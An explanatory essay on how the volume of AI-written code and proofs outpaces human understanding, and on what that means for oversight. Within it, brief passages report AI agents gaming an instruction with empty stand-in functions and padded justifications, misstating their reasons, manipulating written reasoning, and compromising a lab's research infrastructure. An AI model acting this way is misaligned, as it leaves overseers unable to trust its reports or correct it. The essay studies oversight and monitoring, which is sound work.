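# The gap between what AI systems produce and what people can understand, as a limit on oversight

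## What the comprehension gap is and what oversight asks of people

The comprehension gap is the difference between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces and how much of it the people responsible understand. The gap matters for oversight, which is people's ability to notice and correct wrong or unwanted behavior by an AI system. It is easiest to see in software, because AI now writes so much code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase by May 2026.

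Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an AI agent one evening to change how the shop retries failed card payments. By morning, the agent has proposed a change of 12,000 lines across 140 files. The change passes every automated test, and the agent writes in a half-page summary that retries are now more reliable. The engineer has until noon to approve the change or send it back. Reading the change once, at five seconds a line, would take nearly seventeen hours.

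An agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, look at the results and keep working for hours without a person. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, including code. Before or while it acts or answers, the model writes reasoning text called a chain of thought, which the engineer may also be able to read.

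After such a model has learned from text, developers train it further. In training on human ratings, people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. In training on verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a test or a comparison with a known solution, and nobody has to read the answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) makes much the same distinction between a "human" and an "algorithmic" training signal. Neither kind of training directly rewards code that this engineer can follow by noon.

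The overnight change is invented, but some real ones are much larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from one programming language (Zig) to another (Rust). Up to 64 copies of Claude at a time wrote the new code over 11 days in May 2026, and the change that Sumner then approved added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one second per line would take 280 hours. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, asked, "How do you review a PR with +1 million lines added?" (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that waits for approval.) Sumner read part of it, comparing a lot of the new code with the old side by side, and went over the translation guide by hand. For the rest, Sumner relied on a test suite with about a million checks and on other copies of Claude whose only task was to find faults.

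### A gap for whom, and for what

The size of the comprehension gap for a piece of code depends on who is reading it, how long they have and what they need to do afterwards. A colleague who built the shop's payment system might find the one risky file in ten minutes. The engineer needs to know far less to try the change on 1% of customers for an hour, with a switch to turn it off, than to maintain it for five years.

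In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) similarly treat comprehension of code as the degree to which someone succeeds in working out what it means, judged against the task at hand. They asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one small Java program themselves and produce another with a chat model. Then they planted faults in both programs and asked the same people to find them. On average, participants worked 20% faster on the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the faults. The differences are modest and the sample is small, but each program was a single method, short enough to read several times, so length can't explain much of the difference. Comprehension fell significantly among participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task, which suggests that people learn a good deal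 about code by building it. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Capability–Comprehension Gap" for a similar decline over time, in which assisted performance rises while the user's own understanding decays.

### Too much to read, or too hard

The engineer may be unable to understand the change for two different reasons. The first is volume. Each function makes sense when the engineer looks at it, but there are 12,000 lines and only one morning to read them. More time or more readers would solve this. The second is difficulty. The agent may have used a scheduling method from a branch of mathematics the engineer never studied, and the engineer could reread the code for a month without being able to tell whether it is right. Extra time would help only if the engineer used it to learn the mathematics.

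*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with one task of roughly each kind. In the first, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In the second, they answered specialist exam questions, many of them on subjects most people know little about. Working alone, four of the five participants on each task scored 49% on the stories and 57% on the exams. The fifth scored 89% on the stories and 84% on the exams. The researchers excluded both of these high scorers from the results because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply. Ten people is a very small sample, but the spread suggests that performance depends a lot on the reader.

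In practice the two forms overlap. Suppose one file in the overnight change makes the shop wait 30 seconds for the bank before it retries a payment, and another file, far down the list, deletes the record of the first attempt after 20 seconds. Each file is readable and looks sensible, but together they charge some customers twice. The engineer could deal with the volume by splitting the 140 files among ten colleagues, but none of them would see the fault, because it comes from how the two files interact.

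*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software agents, found that the agents wrote code faster than developers could understand it, and that the code was also hard to understand. Teams under pressure knowingly put off understanding it. "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward," one participant said. The study uses the term "comprehension debt" for the accumulated part of a system that works but that nobody responsible for it understands.

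In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI work to do damage long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. Bun's rewrite fits that view. It introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped), and each one Sumner describes can be explained in only a few lines once somebody has found it.

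### Four jobs for an overseer

Oversight includes audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. At any of these stages, the person responsible for judging the system's work (the overseer) may have to catch errors, notice unwanted aims, choose what happens next or answer for the result. A person can understand enough to do one of these jobs but far too little to do another.

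To catch errors, an overseer needs a clear idea of what the output should do and enough detail to see where it fails. That detail can be narrow. In a debate, two models argue over an answer in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that the judge might only have to settle which version of a software library is running. But even a narrow question can be hard to answer. Most of the regressions in Bun's move from Zig to Rust came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code had a necessary step inside an assertion, a line that checks that something is true. Zig always runs that step, but Rust removes the whole line, including the step, from the version released to users. A reviewer who didn't know this about Rust could compare the two lines closely and still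 miss the error.

To notice unwanted aims, a person has to ask what the system was in effect trying to achieve and whether anyone wanted that. At one stage Sumner instructed Claude to get every part of the new program to compile, or convert without errors into something a computer can run. Copies of Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. They also started writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner spotted the pattern and told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. This took more than knowledge of Rust, because Sumner had to know what the instruction was for and what an honest attempt at it looks like. Bodkin and colleagues list worse things that unread output can contain, such as faked tests, destructive actions and ways around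 security controls.

Deciding what to do next takes the broadest understanding, though perhaps not the deepest. To decide whether the shop should build its refund system on top of the new retry code or throw the code away, the engineer would have to know which designs the agent passed over and what this one will make hard later on. Anthropic describes this kind of judgement, including which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end, as the part of research where people still have the advantage. Comprehension debt also becomes a problem at this point. The participant who kept moving forward as long as the code ran also said that when it's time to restructure the code, "you have no way to begin."

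Someone also has to answer for the result. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on writing software by prompting, cites the policy of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Contributors must label AI assistance, and an AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line with which a developer certifies a contribution. Bodkin and colleagues hold that whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, including what AI did. They expect every key aspect to be understood by someone among those responsible, though no one person has to understand everything. If customers complain of double charges, for example, the person who understands that part has to work out which assumption failed and what to change. But a person can sign without understanding anything, and the rule then establishes little beyond who signed.

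### Legibility, faithfulness, verification and monitorability

Discussions of AI oversight often run these four words together. The overnight change could have any one of the properties and lack the others.

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check a piece of output or reasoning. The legibility of the overnight change depends on whether this engineer can trace what happens to a failed payment, and how long that takes. Faithfulness is whether an explanation or reasoning text reflects the process that produced the output. Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning that it lengthened the waiting time because banks respond slowly at night. That explanation is legible, but if the agent actually tried one number after another until a failing test passed, it is unfaithful, and it gives the engineer a reason that played no part in the choice.

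Verifying an output means establishing that it meets a stated standard, with or without understanding why. If the standard is that none of 400 test orders leads to a double charge, a successful test run verifies the output, even if the engineer has not opened a single file. But the run does not show whether a kind of order that nobody thought to include would lead to a double charge.

Monitorability is how well a monitor, whether a person or another program, can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its reasoning text and other evidence. If the agent weakened a test in order to pass it, a monitor might find this in the log of edits even if it never appears in the reasoning text. An agent can therefore be fairly easy to monitor while its code remains hard to read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. When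 a monitor has only the reasoning text, monitorability depends on whether that text includes, in readable form, the incriminating part of the reasoning behind any harmful act that requires reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of one language model, uses a test by Guan and colleagues in which experimenters alter something in the model's input and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, they check whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change in the model's reasoning.

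### Where the worry came from

The worry predates AI agents that write code overnight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed "scalable oversight" as one of five practical research problems and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot's owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect for hours after every training attempt. Training therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper suggested, as one remedy, showing the robot the careful verdict on a small share of its attempts, so that it has to learn which quick checks predict that verdict. In this version of the problem, the owner could judge the work well if they had enough time.

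Two years later, Christiano and colleagues addressed tasks where more time alone would not help. They described some work, such as managing the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do it nor take in enough to judge how well an agent does it. They proposed that a person break a hard question into easier ones, have copies of the model answer those, and train the model on the combined answer, repeating the process as the model improves. The method worked on five toy problems, but a fixed program stood in for the person, so the experiments did not show whether people can break up real tasks in this way.

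In 2022 Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. No such system existed then, so they imitated the situation with a method called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, lets the participants work with the model, and has experts grade the outcome only at the end. In this experiment, an answer key replaced the experts. Just by chatting with an unreliable assistant, participants beat the model's own score by about 10 percentage points and their unaided score by up to 36. The result was encouraging, but every question had a known answer and only about four choices, which is very different from reviewing 12,000 lines of code in a morning.

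*AI Alignment*, a broad survey of the field first released in 2023, traces the problem to two practical challenges: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate. These correspond roughly to volume and difficulty. Research on how human readers can handle the volume seems to have lagged. Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses scalable oversight methods like those from 2018 and 2022 in production.

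## The argument that human comprehension is the limiting factor

Until recently, writing code took longer than reviewing it. Reviews often sat in a queue, but the reading itself was quicker than the writing. As Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, points out, teams therefore never felt that they ought to program more slowly. AI agents have reversed this. The argument that human comprehension limits oversight starts from that reversal:

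1. AI output grows much faster than people's capacity to read it.
2. Good oversight requires someone to understand the output.
3. Nothing except a person can supply that understanding.
4. Human comprehension therefore limits either the pace of safe work or the quality of oversight.

There is good evidence that AI output is growing faster than people's capacity to read it. Whether oversight requires anyone to understand that output, and whether it has to be a person, depends much more on the kind of work.

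### How fast output is outgrowing reading

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The figure measures running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, summed across agents running in parallel. An agent can run all afternoon and produce nothing useful, or spend the time watching an experiment and leave very little to read.

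At Anthropic, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. A reviewer's workload, however, depends mostly on quantity. If every merged line had one human reader, an engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would now need eight hours. Anthropic reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck."

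Some researchers say that people have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two people's impressions, and they may not be typical of OpenAI, where agent use varies widely. The median researcher there uses a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000.

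Google's account suggests that people are more involved than this. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, human developers review the AI-generated code. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But a developer can intervene by typing "the test still fails, try again" without understanding anything the agent wrote. If longer tasks often need a person's help, each additional task also uses up more of that person's attention.

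### Review comments in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strain in public pull requests from 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter contained between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes. To treat all periods alike, they counted only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of a change's submission.

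Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. The share of changes that received at least one formal human review barely moved, staying near 80% for changes with no trace of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such a trace, though that gap disappears when the researchers weight repositories by their number of contributors.

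Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. The researchers' monthly figures can also be used to calculate the average size of a reviewed change and the average number of comments it received.

| Merged changes with a human review | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
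| Average comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half because reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change and the changes were 65% to 110% larger. That is roughly what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for each change, whatever its size.

The decline in comments could have other explanations. The code may have improved, or automated checks may have removed the small faults that people used to comment on. The line counts also include generated files, which nobody would comment on. Comments fell even on changes with no detected AI use, which could mean that something other than AI is responsible, or that the detection misses a lot of AI-written code because it relies on labels that many tools never leave. A reviewer can also understand a change and have nothing to say about it. Bodkin and colleagues treat the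 decline only as suggestive of reduced attention.

The share of changes reviewed by people fell most among what the researchers call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Such accounts supplied 4.7% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But among repositories that were active throughout, the June figure is 44%, so most of the drop comes from projects that entered the sample later. The researchers classified these accounts by volume alone and do not know how many use AI.

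### Reading a million lines

Bun's move from Zig to Rust allows a direct comparison of writing time with reading time. Copies of Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated the original 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 11 days. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, reading as much code as the original contained would take about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. Unfamiliar code could easily take twice as long. At the same assumed rate, reading all of the million or so lines that the change added would take about 2,520 hours, or 315 working days. At the peak, the copies of Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take the reviewer more than three hours to read.

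Paying for more reviewers would have solved the problem of reading the change. At the same rate, 29 reviewers working full time could have read all of it in the 11 days it took to write. They would still have had to find the faults that come from how distant files interact.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how high that cost is. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, that review makes up a fraction h of it, and that AI makes everything else s times faster. Review still takes h. The rest used to take 1 − h and now takes (1 − h)/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

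1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If review is a fifth of the work (h = 0.2) and everything else goes eight times faster, the whole job goes 3.3 times faster, and review takes two-thirds of the new total time. If everything else goes a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only 4.8 times faster. The speedup can never exceed 5, because review still takes a fifth of the original time.

Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite Bun by hand. Assuming four people, that is about 1,000 person-days. Reading every new line would take 315 person-days, so a team that read all of it could go at most about three times faster than by hand. Sumner did it in 11 days, about 90 times faster than by hand, not counting the supervision that continued afterwards. Nearly all of that difference comes from not having a person read most of the code.

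The argument concludes that a team can either keep the human reader and lose most of the speed AI offers, or drop the reader and lose whatever oversight the reader provided. Ronacher writes that if a project does neither, and changes arrive faster than people can review them, the queue grows without end and many changes are out of date before anyone gets to them. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting in February 2026. Another project, Pi, has kept human review by automatically closing changes from people its maintainers don't already trust and sometimes pausing contributions altogether.

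Most teams read part of the output. Whether that is enough depends on how much an overseer has to understand.

### What developers understand of the work they approve

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how developers oversee agents. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The interviewers did not define oversight, and asked what each person did before, during and after an agent's run.

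The study found four kinds of oversight, two of which take place before the agent writes anything. Developers set limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete, and they plan the work with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. The other two are watching the agent while it works and reviewing the result. Participants talked about review the most. Hardly anyone watched the agent work, and most participants never made a point of reading its reasoning.

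A few participants reviewed the code very thoroughly. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," said one, who did so because colleagues make decisions that rely on this participant knowing exactly how the code works. Instead of reading the code, many of the others checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One participant felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers.

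Reading every line of code did not always mean understanding it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted they weren't able to judge Go code.

The interviews also suggest that Amdahl's formula overestimates the speed-up, since it assumes that review takes as long as it did before. One participant wanted to change something like a font size in code an agent had written, and spent quite a while working out how the code worked. Another said that each time the agent fixes a problem, it may also alter something else, so the reviewer has to reread the whole change. If these problems make review take 50% longer, the maximum speed-up in the earlier example falls from 5 to 3.3.

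These experienced developers approve work they only partly understand, and they regard this as reasonable day-to-day practice. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But the study did not measure how many faults the shortcuts let through, so it doesn't establish whether they are safe or whether good oversight is possible without understanding. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer.

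The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, partly to make the results easier to review. They were already cutting the work down to what they could follow, which is the kind of limit the argument predicts. Agents in 2026 run for much longer, and it's unclear whether people still divide the work so finely.

The Bun rewrite is evidence against the idea that someone must understand every line. In July 2026, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new version of Bun was already running on millions of devices. Nobody had read most of the new code, yet it evidently worked well enough to ship. But a translation is an unusually favorable case, because the old program defines what the new one should do and a large test suite already existed. The online shop's new payment code has no older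 version that retries payments correctly, so someone has to know what the correct behavior is before any test can check it.

### The comparison with human managers

A manager with 40 staff does not read everything they write, but is still considered in control. The same may be true of a person overseeing AI agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues see programmers becoming "developer-managers," who plan and judge the work while agents do most of the coding.

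Sumner's supervision of the rewrite looked a lot like management. Before translation began, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how patterns in one language should map onto the other. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. About two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude started using commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Throughout, Sumner preferred to correct the process that produced the code rather than the code itself. One person could supervise a million lines this way because a flaw in the process tends to show up in many places, and fixing it once fixes them all.

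The comparison with managers correctly suggests that an overseer doesn't have to read everything. But managers can leave so much unread partly because of facts about their staff that may not be true of AI agents.

The most important difference from an ordinary team is that when an agent writes the code, there may be no person who understands it. In an ordinary team, the person who wrote the code usually does. A manager who doesn't understand it knows whom to ask, and can expect a reasonably honest answer from someone who will still be there next month. The manager can also ask an agent, but its account of its own work may be wrong. One interview participant estimated that their agent was wrong about why it had done something 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident in those cases.

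Sixty-four copies of one model are also likely to share the same misunderstanding, whereas forty employees have different training and habits, so one person's misunderstanding usually stays in that person's work and a colleague may notice it. Managers learn from long experience what each employee tends to get wrong. Developers learn similar things about their agents, but they have to relearn some of them whenever a new model arrives.

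Ronacher argues that if machines can't be held accountable, people can't step aside and must be able to understand what machines produce. But people often accept responsibility for things they don't understand. In Ronacher's own example, the textile industry, responsibility for bad cloth moved from the weaver to the factory, which replaced the cloth. That arrangement suits software whose faults are easy to find and undo. If a shop can switch off new retry code within a minute and refund the few customers it overcharged, the owner doesn't need to know how the code works. The owner does need to understand code that deletes the only record of what customers paid, because that damage can't be undone.

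### Whether anything can replace a human reader

Tests, comparison with an older program, and trials on a small number of customers can all catch errors without anyone understanding the code. One interviewed developer would go further and treat the code as something nobody needs to read, provided that people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. When the requirements changed, people would update the tests and have the AI write the code again.

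Reading tests instead of code would greatly reduce how much people have to understand, but somebody would still have to read the tests and judge whether they cover what matters. A person might be able to study 400 well-chosen tests in a morning, but never 12,000 lines of code. AI reviewers are the most serious challenge to the claim that only people can supply understanding, because they can read as fast as other AI systems write. Anthropic already has an AI reviewer read every proposed change to its code.

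The argument therefore holds in a weaker form than its premises suggest. Comprehension limits oversight only where people cannot state clearly what they want, cannot check for it easily, or cannot undo the damage if the check was wrong. It also limits almost all decisions about what to build next, because tests rarely settle them.

### Other candidates for the limiting factor

Even where comprehension is a limit, computing power may be a tighter one, though it limits how much AI systems produce rather than how much people can understand. OpenAI calls it a gating factor for research progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic thinks that if AI systems could build their successors without help, the pace would depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. A shortage of computing power therefore gives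 the people who read AI output some relief, and ending the shortage would give them more to read.

Unclear goals are a better alternative explanation for what limits oversight. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent asked for a route from X to Y with a stop at T builds exactly that route, when good code would have let the user choose how long to stop. Another said that writing a coherent prompt is like constructing a story, which is hard to do in 15 seconds. If the engineer at the online shop has never decided whether a customer should wait an hour or a day for a second payment attempt, she can't tell whether the code is right, even if she understands it perfectly. Anthropic has a related problem, because its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

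An overseer may also understand a problem but have no power to act on it. One of the interviewed developers used an agent that another team had set up, and did not think they could choose which model it ran on. OpenAI did have this power over its own systems in July 2026, when it temporarily shut down the service in which training ran after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59% the following week. But about 85% of that decline came from researchers moving to other models, so an overseer with authority over one system may only shift the work to another.

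Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes another limiting factor. He expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring," Kahn reports, because models are becoming able to manipulate their written reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. This is close to the comprehension argument, since people need to understand something about a monitor before they have grounds to trust it. But the two limits are distinct, because an engineer could understand every line of a model's finished code and still not know whether the model had tried to break out of its test environment while writing it. More time to read the code would not settle that, though a reliable record of the model's actions might.

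## Why more accurate output does not close the gap

If an AI system's work were always correct, people might not need to understand it. Mathematics is the best test of that idea, because a computer can verify a proof that nobody has read.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step, without a conventional paper. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 21 working years to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent program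 checked it in under 28 minutes.

### What a proof checker settles

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. They had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves this statement, and that every step is valid.

Machines did nearly all of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only its statement. Several others, written by different authors in different programming languages, then checked the steps of the proof.

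Only people could confirm that the statement was the right one. This was easier because Mathlib already contained it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that a person has to read only two files to know what the proof proves. The other 175,185 contain the argument. Someone who understands those two files and trusts the checkers has excellent reason to believe the hypothesis without knowing why it is true.

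### Three correct proofs, understood to different degrees

Nobody seems to understand the whole argument yet. Alpöge relied on Claude for parts of the mathematics and released the proof before mastering them. Alpöge decided not to post an English version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean code does prove the inequality, so a reader of the guide has to trust the code for the hardest part. Another reading aid, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and traces the difficulty to a single estimate.

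Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of only 76,000 lines. One person could read that in about five weeks, which largely solves the problem of volume, but the text is still difficult to understand. The same group also made an edition meant to be readable, which is about four times as long.

Hardly any mathematicians doubted the hypothesis, so learning that it is true changes less than one might think. Mathematicians hoped that a proof would contain ideas they could use elsewhere. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) reports that they can't yet tell whether this one does, because it is long, broad and still rough.

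The invariant subspace problem had a very different outcome. In finite dimensions, every linear transformation of a complex space maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every bounded transformation of a Hilbert space, the most natural infinite-dimensional counterpart, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a transformation with no such subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and it explains in a few sentences what was new. In October OpenAI had solved an easier version by keeping the blocks that make up the transformation separate, whereas Claude joins copies of one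 block through small perturbations.

Human understanding cannot replace a machine check. In 2013 two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced a proof of the opposite answer to the same problem. A gap came to light within days, and they withdrew the paper because they could not close it. Three of the papers OpenAI released in October, none of which came with Lean code, have also been retracted over a sign error. For people who want to know only whether a theorem is true, a well-run machine check is better than an expert's opinion.

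People went beyond reading the proof in the case of the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and many results in computer science rested on the hypothesis that no method does substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that hypothesis with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1% of the time, ignoring constant factors, so speed is not why people are interested in the method.

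An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof. The model reinvented things it could have cited and used more algebra than it needed, and its proof was hard for non-experts to read. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the proof and strengthened it by removing its reliance on random choices and extending it to questions that arrive one at a time.

All three results are correct, but they differ greatly in what people can do with them. Hexagon, a preprint site, labels correctness and human understanding separately. Its page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) mentions a Lean version of the proof and carries the label "Human understanding: some parts."

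Training a model to be more accurate does not by itself make its output easier to understand, and can make its writing denser. Training a model to be easier to check reduces its accuracy somewhat, a loss known as the legibility tax.

### Correct by what standard

Output can only be correct relative to a specification, a statement of what it should be or do, and the specification can easily be wrong. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The lines compile, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

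At least nobody could prove that statement, so anyone who tried would eventually find the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone adds a condition that no numbers can meet, such as n being both at least 3 and less than 3. The theorem is then true because it applies to no numbers, and a very short proof of it will pass every checker. Someone has to read the statement to notice that it is empty.

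Statements that claim too little are common, though usually for innocent reasons. Xena counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily believe that a machine had checked the proof of the conjecture.

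Smaller mismatches occur even in careful work. OpenAI also refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which says roughly that a standard logic puzzle cannot be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. In the invariant subspace case, Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper's. A separate document lists the differences, including a factor of two in one estimate. Only someone who understood both versions could know that these differences do not threaten the results.

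Mistakes in software specifications tend to be worse because the specification is rarely complete. Suppose the online shop's new retry code passes all 400 test orders. While reading the code, the engineer sees that it treats a payment as failed if the bank doesn't answer within ten seconds, and she remembers that banks sometimes take the money and answer late. No test covers this case because nobody had thought of it, and she thought of it only because she followed what the code does. A more accurate agent would also have passed the same 400 tests.

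People can study the specification instead of the output, much as they might read tests instead of code. This works very well for the Riemann hypothesis, but less well for the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what it means. That leaves far less to read, but Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, which is still open, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

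An error in a shared definition affects every later theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but expect a badly run effort to do "lasting damage." Formalization therefore only reduces how much people have to understand, though sometimes by a factor of thousands, and it requires a full specification. The overnight payment change has only a short request and some tests.

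### More output, more flaws

Even with a perfect specification, a lower error rate can come with more errors. Suppose a company's reviewers can read 200 randomly chosen changes a month and catch every flaw in the changes they read. If a better AI model makes a fifth as many mistakes per change but produces ten times as many changes, the total number of mistakes doubles, while the reviewers can still read only 200 changes a month.

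| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share flawed | 5% | 1% |
| Flawed changes | 50 | 100 |
| Flaws that reviewers catch | 10 | 2 |
| Flaws that get through | 40 | 98 |

If N is the number of changes, p the share that are flawed and C the number that reviewers can read, then p × (N − C) flaws get through. To keep that number at 40 with 10,000 changes, the new model would need a flaw rate of about 0.4%. The flaw rate would have to fall twelvefold to offset a tenfold increase in volume, because reviewers now read a much smaller share of the changes.

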